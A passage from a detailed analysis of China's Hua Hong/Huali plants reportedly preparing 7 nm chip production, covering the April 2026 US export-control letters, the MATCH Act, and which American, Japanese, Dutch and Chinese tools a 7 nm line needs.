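If Huali has a choice of processes, it would probably start with N+2, the older one, because it gives a new producer fewer chances to make mistakes. Ahmad and Wagner measured the tightest wires in N+2 at about 40 nm apart, which one round of doubling can produce. In N+3 they measured 32.5 nm, which appears to need two rounds.

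### What a tape-out would prove

The Biren claim is the most concrete because it involves a particular customer and chip. Biren designs graphics processors for AI, and its earlier products used TSMC's 7 nm process. The US put Biren on a trade blacklist in 2023, and the company lost access to TSMC soon afterwards, so it had a strong reason to test a new Chinese production line.

At tape-out, a designer sends a finished design to the fab, which then makes the first chips for testing. To get that far, Biren would need Huali's design rules and a reliable description of how Huali's transistors behave. If the report is right, Huali therefore had a defined process by March 2026, not just a research programme. The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from one anonymous person, and Biren did not respond to Reuters.

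A production line can also make a few working prototypes for a designer to test long before it is ready to supply a data centre. Suppose a new process leaves an average of one flaw per square centimetre, scattered at random. About 37% of 1 cm² chips would then have no flaws, but only about one in 3,000 chips of 8 cm² would. A wafer holds about 60 of the larger chips, so the fab would have to process about 50 wafers to get one without flaws. Spare circuits on the chip would improve these odds a good deal.

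Huali's real yield is unknown, and Reuters could not establish the line's manufacturing efficiency. It would be surprising if Huali did better in its first year than SMIC has. Analysts told Reuters that SMIC's 7 nm yields were still weak after several years of production, and one person told Nikkei Asia that "the quality and quantity of the output" remained the main bottleneck.

A tape-out also does not commit Biren to buying anything. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, which would leave more room for Biren and other small customers. Biren may be trying Huali as a second supplier or using it to improve its bargaining position with SMIC.

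### Whether these could be "China's most sophisticated chips"

According to Reuters' sources, US officials believe the two plants "may make China's most sophisticated chips". Taken literally, this was almost certainly untrue of Fab 6 in April 2026, because SMIC was already selling chips made on a process at least as advanced as any Huali was reported to be preparing.

The evidence for SMIC's process is far better than the evidence for Hua Hong's, because laboratories have examined SMIC's product. TechInsights took apart a Kirin 9030 and identified it as an N+3 chip (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes the firm as calling it "China's most advanced domestic semiconductor manufacturing to date". Ahmad and Wagner also identified the chip as N+3 in their own laboratory. They calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors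 per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

N+3 is still a 7 nm-class process. TechInsights found it considerably less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. It also takes more work than TSMC's equivalent, because SMIC seems to need two rounds of doubling for wiring that TSMC can make with one. If Huali starts with N+2, its chips will be less advanced than those made on N+3. The dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner give imply that the same circuit takes up about 22% more area on N+2.

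The officials' belief makes more sense if read more loosely. The word "may" could refer to the future, and a plant with a licence for N+3 could eventually match SMIC's best. Officials might also have meant that the plants would join the small group able to make 7 nm chips at all. Or they may have been thinking of the product, since an AI processor is much larger and more strategically important than a phone processor, even if it uses a slightly older process. If Huawei is moving AI chips to Hua Hong, this last reading would be enough to explain Washington's concern.

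All these readings suggest that Fab 6 could become a second source of chips that only SMIC can make now, which is a more modest claim than the one in the press.

### Fab 8a

The evidence for Fab 8a is much weaker. Reuters did not mention the plant in its March report, and no source has publicly described a process or customer for it.

The main reason to think Fab 8a is an advanced plant is that US officials included it in the same letters as Fab 6, so it would be circular to use this as evidence that the letters were justified. Huali's reported plans provide some independent support. Two of Reuters' sources said the company wanted to expand its 7 nm production after the first stage. Fab 6 already makes 28 and 22 nm chips for other customers, so a larger 7 nm line would have to displace that work or go into a new building, and Fab 8a would be a natural place for it. But an ordinary 28 nm expansion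 would also need a new building, and the two projects would look much the same from the outside until the tools arrived.

### What came out between May and December 2026

Outsiders can check a claim that a fab makes advanced chips by obtaining and examining one of the chips. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* (James) describes how TechInsights did this in 2023, after rumours that SMIC had made a 7 nm processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Its analysts obtained the phone, took it apart and confirmed the rumours.

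No laboratory appears to have published anything similar for Hua Hong by early December 2026. Neither Huawei nor Biren is known to have announced a chip made there. Apart from the statement about SMIC's licence, little new evidence emerged in the months after the letters. DIGITIMES ran a headline on 21 May about the US targeting "Hua Hong's 7nm nodes", but the story was about the letters. The same day, it reported that SMIC and Hua Hong had set up a joint platform for buying materials, to reduce their dependence on the United States. This makes cooperation between the two rivals more plausible, but it has no direct connection with 7 nm chips.

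In July, Chinese chip designers' prospects still depended on SMIC. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, described SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Designers would have depended less on SMIC if Hua Hong had been selling 7 nm wafers in any volume. Huawei's next phone chip also appeared to depend on SMIC. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei planned to stack layers of the same 7 nm-class silicon used in the Kirin 9030.

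News from the listed company neither supports nor weakens the case that these fabs can make advanced chips. In *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*, Li (2026) reported in November that the company hoped to profit from AI through power-management chips and silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data. Neither product needs a 7 nm process, and Fab 6 appears to belong to a different company.

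The lack of teardowns or customer announcements so far is only weak evidence against the 7 nm claim. Reuters' sources expected the first production capacity at the end of 2026, and an advanced chip takes several months to pass through a fab, so few finished products would have reached customers by December even if Huali had kept to its schedule. AI processors are also harder for a laboratory to obtain than phones, because most of them go straight into data centres. If the line works, teardowns or announcements should start to appear during 2027, and their absence at the end of that year would be stronger evidence against the claim than it is now.

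## What the letters forbid, and where their reach ends

The April letters stop their recipients from shipping certain tools and materials to Fab 6 and Fab 8a without a licence, which the Commerce Department will probably refuse. They do not bind companies that never received one, and they almost certainly leave Dutch and Japanese toolmakers free to supply both plants. It is unclear from Reuters' account whether the letters cover spare parts, repairs or tools that American companies build abroad. By early December 2026 no published rule appeared to have replaced the letters, but Congress was close to voting on a bill that would go much further.

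### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The letters probably rest on BIS's section for advanced chip plants, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It lets BIS inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for a particular shipment to "a certain end-user". To do so, BIS must see an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in an activity the section restricts, such as making advanced chips in China.

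Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give such a notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS does not have to publish anything or consult the industry first, so it can act in days, while a new rule might take months.

Other sections of the regulations give BIS similar powers, and it may have used one of those instead. But this section would explain why the letters reportedly target Huali as well as the two plants, because a notice under it must identify an end-user.

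The requirement can cover any item "subject to the EAR". That includes everything in the United States, American-made goods wherever they are, and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology. A company that receives a letter must apply for a licence before shipping such an item to the named customer. BIS reviews applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial.

Under an exception in the section, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and does not itself need a licence under the section. An American toolmaker could argue that refusing a licence for its etcher would only shift the sale to a Japanese competitor. Nobody has reported whether the April letters keep this exception or set a stricter policy.

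The letters are not quite a ban, because BIS could license a replacement part for Fab 6's ordinary 28 nm line and refuse everything else. It could also withdraw the letters quietly, which is how it sent them.

The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) public list of restricted foreign companies and organisations. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations* explains that BIS imposes licence requirements on exports to each listed entity, reviews applications strictly and limits the usual exceptions. A listing binds every seller in the world that handles goods under American jurisdiction, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it. In April 2026, according to FDD, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions, although the Pentagon had reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its own list of Chinese military companies in November 2025.

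### What counts as an advanced chip, and as a facility

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* sets the threshold for the tool controls. Logic chips are "advanced-node" if they use "a non-planar transistor architecture" or have a production technology node "of 16/14 nanometers or less". Non-planar transistors include the fins described earlier, so a 7 nm chip meets both tests. The 28 and 22 nm chips that Huali advertises meet neither, assuming they use ordinary flat transistors.

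The same document defines a facility as "a building or outdoor area in which people use an item", where the item is "built, installed, produced, or developed for a particular purpose". The definition is loose, and BIS's first published answers to questions about the 2022 rules addressed how it applies to chip plants, according to the National Law Review.

The rule applies to a whole building, not to particular wafers, so if Huali makes 7 nm chips in the same building as its 28 nm chips, the controls cover goods for both lines. A separate building next door counts separately. If Fab 8a is the second phase of the Kangqiao site, as seems likely, evidence about Fab 6 would not by itself bring the new plant under the rule, so officials who wanted to cover both fabs had good reason to name both.

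### Why the existing rules were not enough

American rules had restricted tools for advanced Chinese plants since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS tightened them in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and again in December 2024. Some of the most advanced tools now need a licence for any destination in China. For other goods, the requirement depends on what the seller knows about the plant:

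| What the seller knows | What needs a licence |
|---|---|
| The plant produces advanced-node chips | Any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary |
| The plant produces chips, but the seller does not know whether any are advanced | Chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US control list |
| The plant produces only older chips | Nothing under this part of the rules |

Knowledge here includes awareness of "a high probability" that something is true or will become true, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The December 2024 rules also added "red flags", or warning signs that a seller should investigate before shipping, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. An order from a 28 nm plant for a tool that only a finer process needs would be an obvious warning sign.

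At the start of 2026, a toolmaker could conclude from Huali's website that Fab 6 made only 28 and 22 nm chips, and ship the plant an ordinary etcher without a licence. Reuters' article of 16 March made that conclusion harder to defend. A cautious seller would have decided that it no longer knew what Fab 6 was making and applied for a licence.

A less cautious seller could still argue that the strictest rule did not yet apply to Fab 6, because the press had reported only development work there. That rule applies where "production" of advanced chips occurs, and the regulations count prototypes and pilot production as development. Huali could perhaps run 7 nm test wafers for months before Fab 6 clearly met the production condition.

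The gap is bigger for Fab 8a. If it is still under construction, it produces no chips, and both requirements in the table refer to plants where production "occurs". The definition of knowledge does extend to future events, so a seller that knew of plans for 7 nm would take a serious legal risk by shipping. But if the customer described the project as a 28 nm expansion, the seller might have no reason to doubt it, and the tools would already be in place when the first advanced wafers came out.

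A letter moves this judgement from the seller to the government. Officials can act on intelligence they cannot show the companies, and they can stop all the main suppliers at once. Otherwise, a toolmaker that turned down a doubtful order might lose it to a less careful competitor.

Press coverage has probably extended the letters' effect beyond the recipients. Under the regulations, a company without a letter must still obey the general rules. Any supplier that follows the news has known since 28 April that Washington suspects these two plants, so it would find it much harder to claim that it believed Fab 6 made only 28 nm chips.

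### Which shipments the letters reach

The Standard, which carried the Reuters report in full, describes the letters' scope in only a few phrases. The letters concern "certain tool shipments" and restrict "tools and other materials" bound for the two facilities. The table shows how those phrases and the published rules apply to the most important cases.

| Case | What the reported wording settles | What remains unknown, and the likeliest answer |
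|---|---|---|
| A recipient ships a new etcher from the US to Fab 6 | It probably needs a licence | Whether every model is covered |
| The recipient's overseas subsidiary ships the same etcher | Nothing | Depends on the letter's wording and on where and how the subsidiary built the tool |
| A recipient sends spare parts | Nothing specific | Probably covered |
| A recipient's engineers repair a tool already in Fab 6 | Nothing | The published rules forbid it without a licence if Fab 6 counts as advanced |
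| An American supplier ships chemicals or gases | The letters cover some "other materials" | Which materials, and whether their suppliers received letters |
| A Japanese or Dutch company ships its own tool | No report lists a foreign recipient | Almost certainly outside the letters |
| A tool goes to another Hua Hong plant, which later moves it to Fab 6 | The letters aim to stop shipments to Huali | Deliveries to the listed company's plants in Wuxi probably remain possible |

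The most important unknown is whether the letters cover shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the letters as an overdue first step, but told Reuters that "to have any effect" they had to capture all shipments from American toolmakers, including those from overseas subsidiaries. All three big American toolmakers have factories in Asia, so they could fairly easily avoid a measure that stopped only shipments leaving the United States.

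How easily BIS could close this gap depends on the tool. An etcher made in California is still under American jurisdiction when a subsidiary in Singapore holds it, so BIS can restrict its delivery to China by addressing the letter to the whole corporate group.

A machine built in Malaysia comes under American jurisdiction only if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, normally more than a quarter, or if one of the "foreign direct product" rules applies. These rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS added two for chip tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One covers certain advanced tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of tools, but only for companies specially marked on the Entity List, and no Hua Hong company was on that list in April. An ordinary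 etcher built in Malaysia for Fab 8a could fall outside both rules.

McGuire's objection is therefore strong, although "any effect" goes too far, because even a narrow letter would stop tools built in the United States. The companies may also choose to apply the letters to their subsidiaries, since guessing wrong can be expensive, as Applied Materials' $253 million settlement showed.

The letters probably cover spare parts too. BIS can restrict "any item subject to the EAR", and it would be odd to slow a plant's upgrade by blocking new tools but allowing parts for the old ones. Servicing may involve no shipment, but separate rules limit what American citizens and companies can do to help advanced Chinese plants. ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, notes that American toolmakers cannot service equipment in such plants, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron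 can. At Fab 6, the published restriction again depends on what the American company knows, unless the letter itself covers servicing.

The phrase "other materials" may mean that BIS also wrote to chemical suppliers, since the three companies in the headlines mainly sell machines. Or BIS may have used the same broad wording in every letter.

The clearest limit on the letters' reach is foreign toolmakers. When BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools in 2024, it exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls. Those controls may stop some sales to Hua Hong, but the April letters add nothing to them. Whether foreign machines can replace American ones is a separate, technical question.

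The rules cover transfers within China, so Hua Hong would need a licence to move an American etcher from an older plant to one making advanced chips. But BIS has little means of checking where a machine is once it is in China. The sponsors of the MATCH Act, the bill now before Congress, want controls on whole companies for this reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that they worry Chinese chipmakers buy tools for older plants and later move them to advanced ones.

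### What happened after earlier letters

BIS has used letters against Chinese chipmaking before, with different results. In September 2020 it told American suppliers that exports to SMIC carried an unacceptable risk of military use, and required licences for some of those exports. Three months later it put SMIC on the Entity List. In 2022 it wrote to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA about tools for advanced Chinese plants. Nvidia disclosed its letter at the end of August, and on 7 October BIS released rules that applied to the whole industry.

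The closest precedent for the Hua Hong letters came after SMIC's 7 nm chip appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of suppliers letters suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. Those letters stopped shipments of materials and parts, not just complete machines. This is the best evidence that the Hua Hong letters cover spare parts, though BIS may have worded the Hua Hong letters differently.

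Reuters noted that BIS under the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations. In May 2025, BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement about five weeks later, during trade talks with Beijing. A published rule takes longer to write but is harder to withdraw as part of a trade deal.

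### What followed by December 2026

More than seven months after the April letters, BIS does not appear to have published a rule extending them to other suppliers or added any Hua Hong company to the Entity List. ChinaTalk judged in June that the tool controls had not changed in substance since December 2024. The letters may therefore still be the only measure aimed at these two plants. BIS could have withdrawn or loosened them without announcing it, but nobody has reported that it did.

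The guidance that BIS issued on 31 May does not cover chipmaking tools, though it is easy to mistake for a follow-up to the letters. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that it concerns sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, even when the buyer is in another country. It confirmed a requirement that dated from 2023. On 4 June, a journalist asked China's commerce ministry about an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), almost certainly referring to this guidance.

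BIS followed this with a new rule on 16 November. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) adds that data centres anywhere will need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Neither report mentions chipmaking tools. Both measures are meant to stop China from buying or renting foreign AI chips, which makes domestic plants such as Fab 6 more valuable to Chinese customers.

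The larger change may come from Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, dates from 2 April, about three weeks before the letters. As introduced, it would give allied countries that make chip tools 150 days to match American controls, including a policy of refusing licences to sell to or service "covered facilities" in China. If they did not, the US government would have to impose the controls itself, and could claim jurisdiction over foreign tools containing any amount of controlled American content. The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and the law would expire after five years.

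These provisions would fill most of the gaps in the April letters by covering Dutch and Japanese tools, machines built by American subsidiaries abroad, and servicing. If the bill covered every Hua Hong plant, officials would no longer have to show that a particular building made advanced chips, and Hua Hong could not legally buy a restricted tool for one plant and move it to another.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it covers every Hua Hong plant. Rep. Baumgartner's office, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, described it as covering all fabs run by Hua Hong, four other Chinese companies, and their subsidiaries and affiliates. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* lists the same five companies for the amended bill, which dropped one type of etching tool from the nationwide ban. But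 ChinaTalk names only SMIC and two memory-chip makers, along with any Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. Under that version, Fab 6 and Fab 8a would be covered only if officials decided they qualified as advanced, the same difficulty that led to the letters.

The word "affiliates" also matters because Fab 6 appears to belong to Huali Integrated, a sister company of the listed Hua Hong Semiconductor. The bill's opening statement, which has no legal force, refers to Hua Hong Semiconductor. A final text that covered only that company and its subsidiaries could miss Fab 6.

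Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that US lawmakers moved in July to include the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures in the annual defence bill. The Dutch government lobbied to have the act taken out. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that if the act passed, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026) in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

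On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the measures to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright. If the act became law at the end of December with the original deadline, the US could wait until late May 2027 before imposing controls on allied toolmakers, or late August with the extension. By either date, Hua Hong would have had more than a year since the letters to buy Japanese and Dutch machines, as far as those countries' own rules allowed.

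## Which tools a 7 nm line needs, and which can be replaced

Japanese and Dutch companies make machines that can do most of what the American tools do in a 7 nm line. Chinese tools can probably handle many of the etching, cleaning and polishing steps, but there is no good public evidence that they can do the finest deposition and inspection work. Lithography machines don't come from the United States. Fab 8a has more to lose from the letters than Fab 6, because Fab 8a probably still lacks most of its machines, while Fab 6 mainly needs additional tools and parts for its existing ones.

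### One fine layer, step by step

To make wires 40 nm apart without EUV, a fab has to turn each line it prints into two. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, made lines this way and measured them after every step. Most of the team worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. With round numbers for the widths, the sequence is as follows:

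1. The fab deposits two films on the wafer. The lower one, the hard mask, will hold the final pattern. The upper one will become temporary ridges.
2. A lithography machine prints lines 80 nm apart in a light-sensitive coating.
3. An etcher cuts the upper film into ridges at the same spacing, each 20 nm wide.
4. A deposition tool covers everything, including the sides of the ridges, with a film 20 nm thick. Engineers call this film the spacer.
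5. An etcher strips the spacer off the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges. Upright strips of spacer remain, 40 nm apart.
6. An etcher transfers the pattern of strips into the hard mask.
7. The pattern now consists of long parallel lines, but a circuit needs separate wires of different lengths. The fab prints and etches one or two more patterns to cut the lines where wires should end.

The fab then etches the finished pattern into the insulator below, fills the trenches with copper and polishes the surface flat.

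The deposition tool sets the width of the lines in this method, because each line is as wide as the spacer is thick. The gaps between lines depend on the etcher too. Every other gap is the space where a ridge stood, so it is as wide as the ridge. The gaps in between are whatever is left over:

remaining gap = 80 nm − ridge width − 2 × spacer thickness.

With 20 nm ridges and a 20 nm spacer, all the gaps are 20 nm wide. If the etcher leaves the ridges 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm. If the spacer is 1 nm too thick, the lines grow to 21 nm and every other gap shrinks to 18 nm. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this uneven spacing "pitchwalking" and says it can reduce a chip's speed and power efficiency.

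A fab can repeat the spacer process to get four lines from each printed one. Raley and colleagues used this method to reduce the pitch from 120 nm to 30 nm, and avoided one etch step by depositing the first spacer directly on the patterned photoresist. Even in a toolmaker's own trial, the width of the final gaps varied by about 12%.

The table compares the work for one layer, assuming two cuts. It leaves out the light-sensitive coating and the layers directly beneath it. It includes one check after each main step, although a production fab would check only a sample of its wafers.

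| Operation | One exposure | Doubling once | Doubling twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films deposited | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Patterns printed | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Etches | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Checks | 2 | 9 | 11 |

A 7 nm chip has several layers like this. In a forecast from the consultancy IC Knowledge, reproduced by Raley and colleagues, the first 7 nm processes double the lines twice for the fins and once for the gates and the finest wires. Spacers are less useful for the small holes that connect one layer to the next, so in the forecast fabs print and etch those in three separate rounds. A 7 nm chip can need up to 34 patterning steps with DUV machines but only nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

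A Chinese fab therefore needs more etching, deposition and inspection tools per wafer than a fab with EUV. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA sell these tools, so the letters could hurt Hua Hong badly even if it kept all its Dutch lithography machines.

### Chinese tools' share of the market

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, citing China's semiconductor industry association, reports that domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura, a state-backed maker of etchers and deposition tools, fifth in the world by 2025 sales.

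These figures are a poor guide to what Hua Hong can replace at 7 nm. Most Chinese fabs make older chips, so a toolmaker can win a large share of the market even if its tools are never used to etch the fins of advanced transistors. Naura has overtaken KLA in sales, but KLA sells inspection tools, which an etcher can't replace. A production line also needs every step to work, so Huali still could not make chips if it found good substitutes for 95% of its tools and none for the rest.

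The table pairs the market shares reported by Tom's Hardware with the public evidence on performance. The supplier lists include only the main companies.

| Tool type | American suppliers | Japanese and Dutch suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | Evidence that Chinese tools work at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Aishengna, SMEE | 18% | None; immersion machines are in testing |
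| Etching | Lam, Applied | Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | Over 40% | Fairly good for some steps |
| Deposition | Applied, Lam | Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, Piotech, AMEC, SiCarrier | Over 40% | Weak for the finest films |
| Ion implantation | Applied, Axcelis | Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Kingstone, CETC | Not reported | Very little |
| Cleaning and polishing | Applied, Lam | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Ebara | ACM Research, Naura, Hwatsing | Not reported | Little, but many steps are less demanding |
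| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied | Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | Skyverse, SiCarrier, AMEC | 25% | None |

People in the Chinese industry are less confident than the sales figures might suggest. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and two other chip companies jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", Tom's Hardware reports. They were arguing for consolidation, which gave them some reason to exaggerate the industry's weakness, but Naura's head also had a reason not to, since doing so could put off Naura's customers.

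### Lithography

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on ASML's immersion machines, according to the March Reuters article in Dawn. Fab 6 must have immersion machines too, although the models are not public.

A first 7 nm line would not need many lithography machines. Huali reportedly plans to start with a few thousand wafers a month. If each wafer takes 34 patterning steps, 5,000 wafers a month would need 170,000 passes through a machine. ASML's NXT:2100i handles 295 wafers an hour, or about 210,000 a month if it never stopped. Two of these, or a few more of an older model, would probably be enough for those steps. Huali designed the plant for about 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and below, so it should be able to spare that many machines by making fewer 28 nm chips.

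Accuracy may be a bigger problem than capacity. The cuts in step 7 have to hit one line and miss its neighbours, and the industry's roadmap for this generation requires patterns to line up within 3.6 nm. ASML's NXT:2100i aligns them to within 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, but Dutch export restrictions now cover even the older NXT:1970i. Chinese customers stockpiled machines before the rules tightened, and bought an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. If Huali got some of them, the restrictions probably won't stop its first line. A much larger line at Fab 8a would need more machines, and the Dutch government can block those even if the American letters don't cover them.

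### The Chinese immersion machines

China may eventually have its own supply of immersion DUV machines. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing them. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and its first customers would include SMIC, the memory-chip maker CXMT and Hua Hong Semiconductor.

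A day later, Potkin (2026) of Reuters, citing one unnamed person, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Potkin's source said that it had absorbed teams from SMEE, China's established maker of lithography machines, and from the startup Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Company and recruitment records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, which supports part of the source's account.

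The "mass production" amounts to five machines a year, while ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025. Potkin's source also said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that the programme had moved into validation, the stage when chipmakers try out a tool on their own lines. No test results appear to have come out by early December.

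According to Tom's Hardware, the machine can reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. Nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns one pattern with another, which matter as much as feature size for a 7 nm line.

The best clue to its quality is an earlier prototype, a Yuliangsheng immersion machine that SMIC began testing in September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared it to an ASML model from 2008. A machine of that standard might still be useful at 7 nm, because the first print in each sequence only has to produce even lines. The spacers then form against the ridges and need no separate alignment. Huali could use the Chinese machine for the first print and keep its best ASML machines for the cuts.

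Many of the machine's critical parts still come from Japan. Tom's Hardware attributes the small output in 2026 to delays at the Japanese suppliers, so a new Japanese export control could slow the programme further. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion machines to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines in testing are consistent with that forecast, but 20 working machines by the end of 2027 would suggest it was too pessimistic.

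It is also unclear which Hua Hong plant would get one. The Information's report names Hua Hong Semiconductor, which could test the machine on 40 nm chips in its own fabs. But a machine designed for 28 nm would suit Fab 6 better, and press reports often mix up the group's companies. Either way, the machines probably played no part in Huali's 7 nm plans for 2026, because a tool in its first year of testing is more likely to delay a new process than to speed it up.

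### Etching

Etching is China's strongest area after cleaning. AMEC, a Shanghai company that specialises in etchers, quadrupled its net profit to 2.8 billion yuan (about $410 million) in the first half of 2026, as Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* reports. AMEC attributed the increase mainly to much larger shipments of high-end etchers for advanced logic and memory chips, and a one-off gain of about 953 million yuan from selling assets. Few plants in China make advanced logic chips, so some of these etchers probably went to SMIC or Huali. AMEC has also said for years that leading foreign chipmakers use some of its etchers at 7 nm and below.

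That is decent evidence that Chinese etchers can handle some steps in a 7 nm line, but it doesn't show which ones. Clearing away large areas of film is easier than shaping fins about 5 nm thick, and a company could truthfully describe an etcher that does either as a tool for advanced chips.

Naura's newest etcher can etch features several hundred times as deep as they are wide, with uniformity on the scale of a tenth of a nanometre, according to TrendForce, which cites the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. The depth is mostly useful for memory chips, since the fins on SMIC's best process are only about ten times as tall as they are wide. A 7 nm line needs the uniformity, but that figure comes from a product launch, not from a customer's production line.

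Tokyo Electron is a much safer substitute. It makes etchers and deposition tools for the world's leading fabs, and City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* reports that it remained visible at China's main chip trade fair in 2026. As long as Japan lets it sell to Huali, losing American etchers will delay Huali more than it limits what Huali can make.

Changing suppliers could take many months, because etching recipes are specific to the machine. Huali would have to run test wafers until the new machine etched the right shape, and then check that later steps still worked. Ahmad and Wagner reported that Huali is adopting a process from SMIC. SMIC's recipes were probably written largely for American machines, because it developed its first 7 nm process before the broad controls of October 2022. If the report is right, each Japanese or Chinese machine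 Huali substitutes would make those recipes less useful.

### Deposition

Deposition is harder to judge because it covers several different jobs. Chinese tools already do many of the ordinary ones, such as laying down thick insulating films. The spacer is much more demanding. Fabs grow it by atomic layer deposition, which adds roughly one layer of atoms at a time, so the film is as thick on the side of a ridge as on top.

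ASM International, a Dutch company, is a leading supplier of these tools, and Tokyo Electron also makes them, so Huali could manage without American spacer tools if the Dutch or Japanese government allowed the sale. The Chinese companies Naura, Piotech and AMEC also make deposition tools, and Morales notes in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker* that all three had record revenues in 2025. But nobody has published evidence that a Chinese tool deposits the spacers on a working 7 nm line.

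Fins also need epitaxy, which grows new crystal on the ends of each fin so that current can get in and out easily. Applied Materials leads this market. ASM International is again the obvious alternative, and there is little public evidence that Chinese epitaxy tools work at 7 nm. Losing American epitaxy tools may hurt Huali more than losing any other American shaping tools.

AMEC's plans suggest that China is still far from replacing all foreign chip tools. Its chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said in August 2026 that the company wanted to cover more than 60% of the types of high-end chip equipment within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Yin expected to reach that target partly by buying other companies.

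### Ion implantation, cleaning and polishing

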